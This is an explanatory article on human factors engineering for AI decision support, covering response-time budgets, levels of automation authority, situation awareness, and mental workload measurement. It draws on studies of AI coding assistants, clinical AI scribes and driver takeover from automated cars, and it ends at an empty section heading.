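# Human factors engineering for AI decision support: workload, attention and response time

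## What human factors engineering is, and how a person and an AI system share a decision

Human factors engineering is the practice of designing equipment, software and jobs around what people can perceive, decide and do in the time they have. It developed around cockpits and control rooms. It now also covers AI decision support, which gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation, and AI systems that act on their own while a person supervises. Both rely on a person noticing what the system has produced, judging it, and acting in time. People cannot always do this, and measurement can help determine whether they can.

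The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines human factors engineering in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as applying knowledge about human behaviour, abilities and limitations to the design of devices, software, tasks, documentation and training, so that use is safe and effective. An August 2026 revision reworded the definition around "adequate usability" and left the guidance's method largely unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective. A central concept in the guidance is the use error, which is an action or omission that the manufacturer did not expect. It leads to a result that the user did not expect, that could hurt someone and that was not caused solely by a device failure. For example, a nurse who misreads a cluttered screen has made a use error, and the preferred remedy is to redesign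 the screen.

### The working method

Engineers begin with a task analysis, which breaks the use of a device into steps. FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter. The user puts a test strip in the meter, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits for a result, reads the number, interprets it, and decides what to do. For each step, the analyst asks what mistakes people might make, what could cause them, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. A mistake can be one of perception (the user cannot make out the digits), thinking (the user takes a low reading for a normal one) or physical action. Decision support mostly changes the reading, interpreting and deciding. Observers can see little of these steps, so testers also have to ask people what they understood.

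Critical tasks are steps where an error could cause serious harm. FDA has manufacturers identify them by the severity of the harm and gives little weight to probability, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors are discovered only when someone tries the device.

Designers next put mock-ups and early versions in front of users, watch them, perhaps ask them to think aloud, then change the design and try again. The best fix is to alter the design so that the error cannot happen, followed by safeguards such as alerts and interlocks. Manuals and training rank last, since people forget their training and may not have the manual to hand. The FDA includes automating an error-prone step among the top-ranked design changes, but someone may then have to watch the automation.

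The last stage is a validation test of the finished design. Participants must resemble the actual users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, and the company's own employees almost never qualify. They perform every critical task under realistic conditions, which may include dim light, distractions and several alarms at once. The test takes place some time after training, so that participants have a chance to forget what they learned. They may no longer think aloud, because people do not do so in actual use. Observers time a task only if speed matters clinically, as with using a defibrillator. Responding to a warning that a patient is getting worse would surely be timed too.

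A test with 15 people will probably reveal a common problem but miss a rare one. A flaw that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵), while a flaw that affects one in a hundred has a 14% chance. When an AI system is usually right, most of the problems it causes are rare, so testers have to insert wrong outputs deliberately and observe how people respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for similar tests in its *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003), with representative users in a realistic setting, covering both normal operation and failures of the automation.

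### From cockpits to control rooms

The discipline took shape around the Second World War, when psychologists began asking why trained pilots crashed sound aircraft. Alphonse Chapanis investigated a series of B-17 bomber runway accidents and found that pilots were confusing the flap and landing-gear controls, which sat close together and felt alike. His solution was to give controls different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Paul Fitts, a psychologist who served in the US Air Force, did related work on cockpits, and in 1951 he edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. Over the following decades, computers took over more of the running of aircraft and industrial plants, and operators became supervisors. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human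 Factors Issues* traces the need for human factors requirements in nuclear plants to the many investigations of that accident.

On Fitts's list, people do better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines do better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once. Some of this is out of date, because pattern recognition and recall from a large store are now much of what people buy AI systems for.

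Designers still use the idea behind Fitts's list in function allocation, when they decide which jobs go to people and which to machines. In its review manual NUREG-0711, the NRC accepts automation for actions that must be very fast, very precise or repeated many times, and wants people to handle functions that need human knowledge and judgment. It also supports giving people work to keep them from getting bored and to keep them aware enough of the plant to step in, regardless of who does the work better. A designer might therefore give a person work that a machine does perfectly well, which Fitts's list gives no reason to do. The NRC also wants designers to consider all of a person's assigned functions together, since allocations that each make sense alone can interfere with one another.

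### One decision on a clock

Suppose a patient on a hospital ward begins to deteriorate at 2:00 a.m., and treatment after 2:40 would be too late to prevent lasting damage. Those 40 minutes are the **time window**, the time from an event to the last moment when action can still prevent the harm.

An AI system reads the patient's vital signs at intervals and raises a warning at 2:12. The 12 minutes since 2:00 are **system latency**, the time from an event or a request to the AI system's output. The system may spend most of that time waiting for the next set of measurements and very little of it computing.

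The nurse is with another patient and doesn't notice the warning until 2:18. She spends nine minutes with the chart and at the bedside working out what it means, then five more fetching what she needs and starting treatment, at 2:32. **Human response time** runs from the AI system's output to the person's first effective action, so here it is 20 minutes, from 2:12 to 2:32. Reading or silencing the warning does not count as an effective action.

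What the nurse had to work with was the **time budget**, the part of the time window that remains for the person after system latency: 40 − 12 = 28 minutes. She made it with eight minutes to spare. In general:

human response time ≤ time window − system latency

If the system had waited for another set of readings and warned at 2:21, the same nurse working at the same speed would have been a minute too late. The inequality is necessary for useful human supervision, because a nurse's skill makes no difference if she is too late, but it isn't sufficient, because she can arrive in time and still do the wrong thing.

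All three quantities vary, so a designer needs to know how often the response fits within the time budget. An average can hide late responses. If the nurse takes 20 minutes on nine nights out of ten and 45 minutes on the tenth, her average of 22.5 minutes is within the budget of 28, but one patient in ten still gets treatment too late.

Nuclear regulators have worked through this problem for fires, after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its back-ups. Some plants rely on staff to go out and operate equipment by hand during a fire. In NUREG-1852 (2007), the NRC distinguishes a feasible action, which a crew has shown it can complete in the time available, from a reliable one, which different crews can repeat under varying conditions with a high success rate. The plant has to allow time for recovering from slips and for conditions a drill cannot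 reproduce, such as smoke, noise and stress. The American Nuclear Society maintains a separate standard for setting and checking such time limits, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). Hospitals could use the same distinction. A nurse who answers a simulated warning in 20 minutes has shown that the response is feasible, but not that it is reliable, which is harder to show.

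Sometimes the time available is enough to decide whether a task should be automated. The NRC advises that if something has to happen within seconds of a pump trip, designers should probably automate it, because operators are unlikely to recognise the trip and act that fast.

### Four functions that designers can automate

The AI system on the ward only raised a warning. It could have done less, or a good deal more, and "more automated" is too vague a phrase to design with. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions:

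- gathering information, as when a bedside monitor records pulse and breathing rate
- analysing it, as when software combines the readings into a risk score
- choosing an action, as when the system recommends antibiotics
- carrying the action out, as when a pump changes a dose

Each of the four functions can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the other three. A ward might automate the gathering of information and nearly all of the analysis, while staff choose the treatment and carry it out. The autonomy of such a system therefore has to be described separately for each function.

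The split also shows which part of the response time each kind of automation shortens. Automatic gathering and analysis can alert the nurse to a deterioration sooner. An automatic recommendation shortens the nine minutes she spends working the problem out, but a nurse who skips that step has no conclusion of her own to check the recommendation against. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it, and can add new coordination work. They therefore judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and second by the automation's reliability and the harm from bad outcomes, whereas many buyers of AI systems would probably reverse that order.

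### Who has the authority to act

A second choice is how to divide authority between the person and the system. The FAA reproduces a ten-step scale, associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that runs from no assistance to a system that acts without human intervention. Four arrangements between these extremes matter most in practice.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | If the nurse does nothing | What she has to do in time |
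|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers options or recommends one | Nothing happens | Decide and act herself |
| Prior approval | Proposes an action and carries it out if she agrees | Nothing happens | Check and agree |
| Veto | Announces an action and carries it out after a set delay | The action goes ahead | Check and stop it before the delay ends |
| Action with later notice | Acts, then informs her | The action stands | Notice and reverse it while reversal is still possible |

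When an AI system needs a nurse's approval before it can start a treatment, good and bad treatments alike are delayed if she is too busy to respond. If the system can proceed unless she vetoes the treatment, both kinds go ahead. Prior approval therefore exposes the patient mainly to delay, while a veto exposes the patient mainly to the AI system's mistakes.

A veto also changes the nurse's deadline. She has to stop a wrong action before the AI system takes it, however long the patient's condition would otherwise allow. Suppose a pump announces a change of dose and waits 60 seconds for an objection. The nurse in the example took six minutes just to notice a warning, so at that speed she would be too late to use her veto.

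On the FAA's scale, a system that gives notice after acting may always inform the user, inform them only on request, or inform them only when its own rules call for it. In the last two cases, a person may never learn that there was an action to reverse. The NRC's scale has five levels (manual, shared, by consent, by exception, fully automatic), and "operation by exception" is easy to confuse with a veto. At that level, the automation runs by itself except in predefined circumstances that call for a person, and an operator's doubts at the time are not one of them.

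Any of these arrangements may allow an override, in which a person replaces or reverses an AI decision, or an automatic system replaces a person's decision. The FAA holds that users should be able to override automation unless there is too little time for them to decide. It also holds that automation should only suggest actions when uncertainty and risk are greater. These rules conflict when a decision is risky and must be made faster than a person can make it.

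### Situation awareness

The nurse used the nine minutes she spent working things out to build situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley called these three parts perception, comprehension and projection. On the ward, perception is seeing that the patient's breathing rate has gone from 18 to 28 a minute. Comprehension is recognising a probable infection. Projection is expecting the patient to need intensive care within the hour. A display full of accurate numbers may give the nurse perception without the other two.

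Situation awareness affects response time. A nurse who has been in and out of the room all evening might need two minutes to respond when her colleague needs nine. A nurse who has left the monitoring to the AI system must work out what is happening within the time budget. The FAA states that users cannot sustain awareness of a system's state passively, and warns that less active involvement may lengthen their response in an emergency. Automation that usually saves time can therefore increase human response time when it fails, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

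*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay applying aviation's lessons to AI, describes China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the crew of a Boeing 747 were relying on the autopilot when an engine failed. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

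## Mental workload: what it is, how it is measured and how AI changes it

**Mental workload** is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. A nurse can have enough time to deal with a warning and still deal with it badly because her mind is on something else. The definition that Longo, Wickens and colleagues proposed in 2022 takes into account the surroundings and the operator's characteristics as well as the task. For example, a chart that a senior nurse understands at a glance may take up all of a student's capacity. Researchers still disagree about the definition, and no single measurement can establish that workload is too high.

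### Why some tasks interfere more than others

In early theories of attention, people dealt with one thing at a time, through a single channel. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a pool of mental effort that people can divide between tasks in different amounts. If two tasks together need more than the pool holds, performance on at least one of them suffers. But a single pool does not fully explain why some pairs of tasks interfere badly while others that are just as hard do not.

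In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens describes comparing more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. In some, making one task harder did not change performance on the other, which should not happen if both tasks draw on a single pool of mental resources. Performance depended on whether the two tasks used the same resources. His multiple resource theory divides these resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Spatial work uses different resources from work with words. Hearing is separate from sight, and within sight, the focal vision that people need for reading is separate from the ambient vision that helps them walk straight or keep a car in its lane.

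Two tasks interfere more when they need the same resources. Using different resources reduces the interference but doesn't eliminate it. For example, reading and listening to speech use different senses, but both require perception and language processing.

Wickens also gives a rough score for interference between two tasks. Each task scores 0 if the person does it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The total is the sum of these two scores plus one point for each of the four divisions on which both tasks need the same resource, so it ranges from 0 to 8. The score could be used, for example, to estimate interference when a nurse is inserting a needle into a difficult vein and an AI system raises a warning about another patient.

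| | Warning as text on a screen | Spoken warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting the needle (difficult) | 2 | 2 |
| Taking in the warning (easy) | 1 | 1 |
| Both need perception | 1 | 1 |
| Both need the same code (one is spatial, the other verbal) | 0 | 0 |
| Both need sight | 1 | 0 |
| Both need focal vision | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted interference | 6 | 4 |

The spoken warning scores lower, and it lets the nurse keep her eyes on the needle. If she were listening to a patient describe his symptoms, the written warning would be better, with a score of 5 against 6, because speech would compete for her hearing. The score leaves out one drawback of speech, which is that sounds tend to seize a person's attention whatever else they are doing. Wickens calls this auditory preemption. The nurse may not want to be interrupted at that moment.

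Wickens and a colleague tested a version of the score against data from a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting a second task. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92% in how they did the second task. It failed for lane keeping, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. The test covered only nine conditions, and the people who ran it had built the model. Wickens recommends the model for comparing designs but warns that it cannot show whether a given design is acceptable.

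### Too much and too little

A person whose task demands less than their full mental capacity has some left for unexpected events, but performance breaks down once demand exceeds capacity. Engineers call this boundary the red line of workload, although Wickens concedes that nobody has found a single scale on which to mark it. People past the red line may also start working differently. Oregon State University's *Research tackles human-AI teaming for critical decision-making* (2025) covers the work of David Kaber, an industrial engineer who describes cognitive tunnelling, in which people under very high workload focus on a narrow set of information, overlook the rest and fall back on whatever worked before. For example, an overloaded nurse might keep adjusting a patient's oxygen and never look at the temperature chart.

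Underload is harmful even though it leaves a person with spare capacity, which Wickens regards as the ideal state. Someone who has had nothing to do for two hours may respond worse than someone who has been moderately busy, probably because she isn't applying the capacity she has. Her attention drifts, and she loses the situation awareness she will need when a warning comes. Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested another explanation in 2002, that capacity itself shrinks when demand stays low. An AI system that takes over the routine part of a job can cause both underload and overload in the same person, because she has long quiet stretches and then gets the hardest cases.

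Textbooks often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an inverted U, with performance best at a moderate workload. The curve goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes and gave them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. The mice learned fastest with a medium shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks went with faster learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart. This experiment is only distantly related to an operator's workload. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, describe a similar curve in research on managers, whose decisions become less accurate once the information they have to process passes some threshold.

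The overload half of the curve is well supported, and the underload half has decent support from studies of people watching for rare events. There is much less support for a single curve with a peak that designers can locate in advance. Without an independent measure of workload, a researcher can also fit the curve to almost any result by deciding afterwards which side of the peak the participants were on.

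### Measuring workload

The most common measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026). After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. A high performance rating means the person thinks she did badly, so a higher rating on any of the six raises the workload score.

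Six scales make 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the person picks the one that contributed more to her workload, and the number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight. A nurse who has just dealt with a deteriorating patient might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
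| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 960 |

Her score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. The whole procedure took participants only about 30 seconds in a simulated-flight experiment, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*. Many researchers nevertheless skip the weights and average the six ratings. Figliè and colleagues did so because the comparisons burden participants and there is little evidence that they add diagnostic value. Without the weights, the same nurse would score 50, so scores of 64 and 50 in two studies could describe the same experience. A more basic weakness is that people answer from memory and can report only the effort they noticed.

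A secondary task avoids this problem by measuring load during the work. The person does the main job and also responds to a simple signal. Slower responses suggest that the main job is leaving less capacity free. In the detection response task, which researchers have used widely to study distracted driving, the person presses a button in response to a signal, such as a buzz against the skin, that comes every three to five seconds. Under the international standard, analysts discard responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and count a signal as missed if no response comes within 2,500 milliseconds. But the second task adds load of its own, so a hospital would not want a nurse doing it while treating a real patient. Multiple resource theory also implies that a task based on a buzz and a button may miss some of the load on resources it doesn't use.

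Pupils widen when people think harder, and the intervals between heartbeats tend to become more even. Sensors can track both without interrupting anyone. Kaber's laboratory feeds such signals, along with brain activity and sweating, to software that estimates an operator's workload within seconds, so that automation can adjust how much it helps. But pupils also respond to light, and the heart responds to movement and worry. These measures also don't show which mental resource is under strain.

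Timeline analysis requires no participants, so engineers can use it before a system exists. They list the tasks that fall within a period, estimate how long each takes, and divide the total time required by the time available. The nurse who received the sepsis warning had a time budget of 28 minutes. Working out the problem and starting treatment took her 14 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If two other patients had needed her for 10 and 8 minutes during the same period, the ratio would have been 32 ÷ 28 = 1.14, and she would have had to delay at least one task.

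The ratio gives a minute of changing sheets the same weight as a minute of diagnosis. It can also hide a short period of overload when calculated over a longer time. Two four-minute jobs that fall within the same five minutes give a ratio of 1.6 for those five minutes, but only 0.13 for the whole hour. Calculated over a working shift, the ratio is called utilisation, the share of a person's time that incoming demands take up.

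These measures often disagree, as psychologists have known since at least the 1980s. The questionnaire captures effort that people noticed and remember. Reaction time reflects the capacity they had left at each moment, and the heart responds to arousal from any cause. A person absorbed in an interesting problem may have little capacity to spare and still rate the work as easy. In *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis* (2026), experts valued property under three conditions. Their task times differed, but their average ratings of mental demand were nearly the same, at 3.38, 3.38 and 3.31 on a five-point scale. A claim that an AI tool "reduces workload" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers measured workload.

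### AI help with code

In 2026, White, Rose and colleagues published *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, an experiment with 20 computer science students. Each student read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long, and could use Google's Gemini on a second screen for three of them. The student had at most four to six minutes to read each piece, then answered four questions about it without AI help. Throughout the reading and the quiz, a small motor buzzed on the student's shoulder or arm, and the student pressed a button on the thumb.

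Students reacted 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. On a half-second response that would be 56 milliseconds, which hardly matters as a delay but is useful as a measure of workload. The slowdown was 12.7% while students were reading. During the quiz, when nobody had access to Gemini, those who had just used it were still 6.9% slower. White and colleagues left out responses that students made while typing to Gemini, because typing delays the button press. Including them would have raised the overall slowdown to 13.5%. The slowdown appeared at all three code lengths and didn't vary reliably with students' Java experience.

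The students' own ratings showed no reliable difference, either on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.18) or on a single question about difficulty (p = 0.16). This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the students didn't report that the work felt easier with AI. But a sample of 20 could miss a modest difference, and the students gave their ratings after the quiz, so each rating covered both the reading and a period when Gemini was unavailable. Even so, the button measure did show a difference among the same 20 students.

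White and colleagues think that AI added to the students' work, because they had to understand the code while also writing requests, reading the replies and comparing them with what was on the other screen. This extra work cannot explain the slower responses in the quiz, when students no longer had to do it. The researchers suggest that relying on Gemini's explanations left students with a weaker grasp of the code, so they had to work harder to answer questions about it. The code stayed visible during the quiz, and some students may have been reading it properly for the first time. About a quarter described using the explanations in place of the code, and one complained of missing vital information while working through the AI's writing.

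The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. Higher load can also come from deeper engagement, as White and colleagues acknowledge. Quiz scores showed no benefit, averaging 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but many students got full marks with or without AI, so the quiz could hardly have detected an improvement. The increase in load might well be smaller for professional programmers with an assistant built into their usual software.

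In a study of coding, by contrast, AI appeared to lower mental load. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 students in Italy and Denmark wrote two short Java programs, one with ChatGPT and one without, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers recorded the students' brain waves and calculated the ratio of theta to alpha waves, which rises with mental load. The ratio was lower with ChatGPT. When the researchers analysed only the second program, this difference was no longer reliable, but students using ChatGPT blinked more, which also points to lower load.

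The researchers took heart and skin measurements only from the 34 students in Italy, and these showed no reliable difference. For most of the signals, differences between students accounted for much of the variation, while the presence of AI and task order together explained less than a tenth. A system that adjusts its help to an operator's pulse or brain activity would therefore have to learn what is normal for each operator.

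It makes sense that AI would lower the load of writing a program and raise the load of reading one, since ChatGPT can write much of a program but readers still have to understand it themselves. However, the two experiments used different measures, and a lower brain-wave ratio could mean either that ChatGPT spared the students some work or that they were paying less attention to the program.

### AI that writes clinical notes

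The largest body of evidence that AI lowers workload comes from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI with 2,885 health workers, and 13 of the studies were about scribes. In one of the best, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. Both scribes lowered the physicians' ratings of task load. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5%. DAX Copilot did not reliably change it, even though its users reported the larger drop in load, so a scribe may reduce effort without saving much time.

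In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load* (2025), Hudson and colleagues had 40 clinicians use an ambient AI scribe in one clinic session and their usual documentation method in another, in random order. The clinicians rated mental demand, time pressure and effort, three of the six NASA-TLX scales. Their combined score was 47% lower with the scribe (118 versus 221). In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson and colleagues followed 263 clinicians across six health systems. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at work could explain some of the drop.

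These clinicians all knew whether they had a scribe, and many people in such studies volunteered because they liked the idea, so they can overestimate the benefit. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), most users reported saving hours each week outside clinic. Computer records for the heaviest users showed that they spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered all users and the two figures concern different parts of the day.

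The pooled results are uncertain. Only two studies were similar enough for Gong and colleagues to combine their ratings of mental demand. The average fall was large, at 1.29 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.64 to a rise of 1.07. The pooled fall in effort was the same size and was statistically significant. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 14 studies, which found a smaller fall in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations, with a narrower interval of 0.49 to 0.93. Those studies varied widely and were generally of low quality. Scribes probably make note-writing feel easier, at least for clinicians who choose to use them.

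The same review found mixed results for other clinical AI. When radiologists at a German hospital used AI to help find prostate cancer on MRI scans, their NASA-TLX scores didn't change reliably and their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. After a children's emergency department in the US introduced AI warnings for sepsis, staff workload scores rose from 43 to 57. Two simulation studies found lower scores with decision support. Paediatricians rated their mental demand at 6.3 with a tool called PedsGuide and 11.8 without it, and the workload score for guiding massive blood transfusions was 57.1 with a support tool and 64.5 with a paper version. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on imaging AI and on decision support as very low.

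In a simulated process control room, AI guidance during plant upsets also improved operators' performance and lowered their workload. But it could reduce their situation awareness as they came to depend on it.

### Work removed and work added

A scribe spares the clinician from writing a note, and she can check the draft against her fresh memory of the conversation. A student with an AI explanation of some code, by contrast, can check it only by reading the code, so he has two things to read instead of one. The radiologists had a similar problem, since they still had to examine the scan. The transfusion tool helped with a decision that staff were already trying to make, while a sepsis warning can interrupt other work and add a patient to reassess.

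Checking AI output can take a lot of time. Burelli and colleagues cite Mozannar and colleagues (2024), who found that programmers using an AI assistant spent 22.4% of their time verifying its suggestions. They also cite Tang and colleagues (2024), whose participants validated code better when they knew that a language model had written it, but also had a higher workload. The extra workload was presumably worthwhile in that case. Even AI scribes require some checking. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), which covers 14 emergency departments, found less documentation burden but noted that clinicians now had to review, edit and legally sign the machine's drafts.

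Gong and colleagues call this the verification burden. None of their 21 studies measured it with a validated instrument, so the idea that checking explains why some tools are helpful and others burdensome remains a good but unconfirmed hypothesis.

Task difficulty also matters. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers either an AI chat assistant or a conventional dashboard and set them three tasks of increasing complexity. The chat users reported less workload overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. An assistant is convenient for looking up a single figure, but a dashboard makes it easier to compare many figures because it shows them all at once. Long answers may also add to chat users' workload. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025),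 mental demand was slightly higher with an assistant that tailored its replies to each person's expertise than with a standard one (5.31 against 5.00), and the researchers suspected that its longer, slower replies were the cause. The study had only 13 participants, so this evidence is weak.

The scribe and code-reading results may differ partly because the studies measured workload differently. The scribe studies used questionnaires, while the code-reading experiment detected an increase using a buzzer test. If White and colleagues had relied on the NASA-TLX, they would have reported that AI made no difference to workload. A similar buzzer test on clinicians checking AI drafts, with actors as patients, would help show how much of the relief they report is real.

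Such a test would still need to count mistakes, because a clinician who signs every draft without reading it would have a very low workload on any of these measures. Researchers could put a few deliberate errors in the drafts and record the detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the supervising person catches, alongside the workload score. If workload fell while the detection rate held steady, the scribe would have saved the clinician some work, but if both fell, she would have stopped checking.

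## How long people take to notice, understand and act

Engineers divide human response time into four stages: noticing the signal, working out what is wrong, choosing what to do, and acting. The nurse with the sepsis warning took six minutes to notice it, nine to work out what was wrong and choose what to do, and five to act. A louder alarm might have helped the nurse notice sooner, but it would not have shortened the two middle stages.

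The stages can overlap or happen out of order. A pilot who feels an aircraft's nose drop will pull back on the controls before he knows why it is dropping. His first action is quick, but he may take much longer to understand the fault.

### Choosing between known signals

Psychologists have measured the choosing stage most precisely. In 1952 William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. Reaction time rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of possible signals doubled. Ray Hyman extended the result a year later, and it became known as the Hick–Hyman law:

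reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals, a is the time a person needs when there is no choice to make, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n. Plausible values are 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b. With two possible alerts, the reaction time is 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.35 seconds. With eight, it is 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65 seconds.

When some signals are more likely than others, the average information per signal, in bits, replaces log₂(n). Each signal with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p). Suppose one of the eight alerts accounts for 90% of all alerts and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally. The average is then 0.75 bits, and the average reaction time falls to 0.31 seconds. People respond quickly to the common alert because they expect it, so the average reaction time is low even though they respond more slowly to the seven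 rare alerts, which may be the dangerous ones.

Practice reduces b, and so does a natural match between signal and response. When people have to press with whichever finger feels a buzz, they respond almost equally fast however many fingers are involved. Designers can use this by putting the control for a problem next to its signal.

### Why diagnosis takes longer

A rate of 0.15 seconds a bit can't explain the nurse's nine minutes, because it would imply a choice involving an implausible 3,600 bits. Her task was different from that of participants in Hick's experiment, who knew that a signal was coming, knew every signal it could be, and had already learned the right response to each. The nurse had to decide whether the warning was genuine, collect more evidence and compare several explanations. Some of that evidence, such as a second blood pressure reading, took time to arrive.

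After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an international panel of aviation regulators looked for evidence on how fast pilots respond to malfunctions. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), cites several FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also responded much more slowly than the FAA assumed in its guidance, even to events they were expecting.

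Automation can lengthen diagnosis further by hiding a fault. An autopilot that corrects for a growing problem keeps the aircraft level, so the crew may see no sign of the problem until the autopilot reaches its limit. By then the problem is larger and the crew has less time to deal with it.

### Drivers taking over from automation

The best-measured real task is taking over a car that has been driving itself. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a request to take over. This request is the AI system's output, and takeover time usually runs from the request until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to take control. In a few experiments, the car issues no request, and researchers time the driver from when the hazard appears.

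*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments covering 4,556 participants. These produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Most were short, with a long tail of slower ones.

Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. A group that averaged three seconds may have included someone who took eight. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the analysis, make the same point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and add that collisions are outliers in the distribution. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) mistakenly describes the 520 averages as individual takeovers.

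The most useful comparisons come from experiments that changed one thing and held the rest constant.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no other task | +0.29 s |
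| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

These factors probably affect different stages. A sound or vibration helps a driver who is looking elsewhere to notice the request. Traffic makes it harder to decide what to do, since the driver can't simply swerve into the next lane. A driver holding a phone has to put it down or steer with one hand, which delays her action. A screen mounted on the dashboard delays her much less. Age had no consistent effect.

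Across all the experiments, average takeover time was 3.95 seconds when urgency was low, 3.03 seconds when it was medium and 2.25 seconds when it was high. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers who had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over took an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. Drivers took longer when they had more time. The slowest average in the analysis, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

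Takeover time reflects how much time drivers think they have as well as how fast they can respond. If a designer allows more time because drivers seem slow, the drivers may respond even more slowly. Drivers given only three seconds can respond in just over one, but reviews link such short time budgets with overreactions and poorer control.

Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Participants usually know they will have to take over at some point, and even one practice run makes them a second faster. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has neither advantage. However, four manufacturers reported average takeover times of only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across 1,143 cases in real cars. Their drivers were probably trained to test automated cars and watching the road, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly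 someone absorbed in a film would take over.

### First touch and regained awareness

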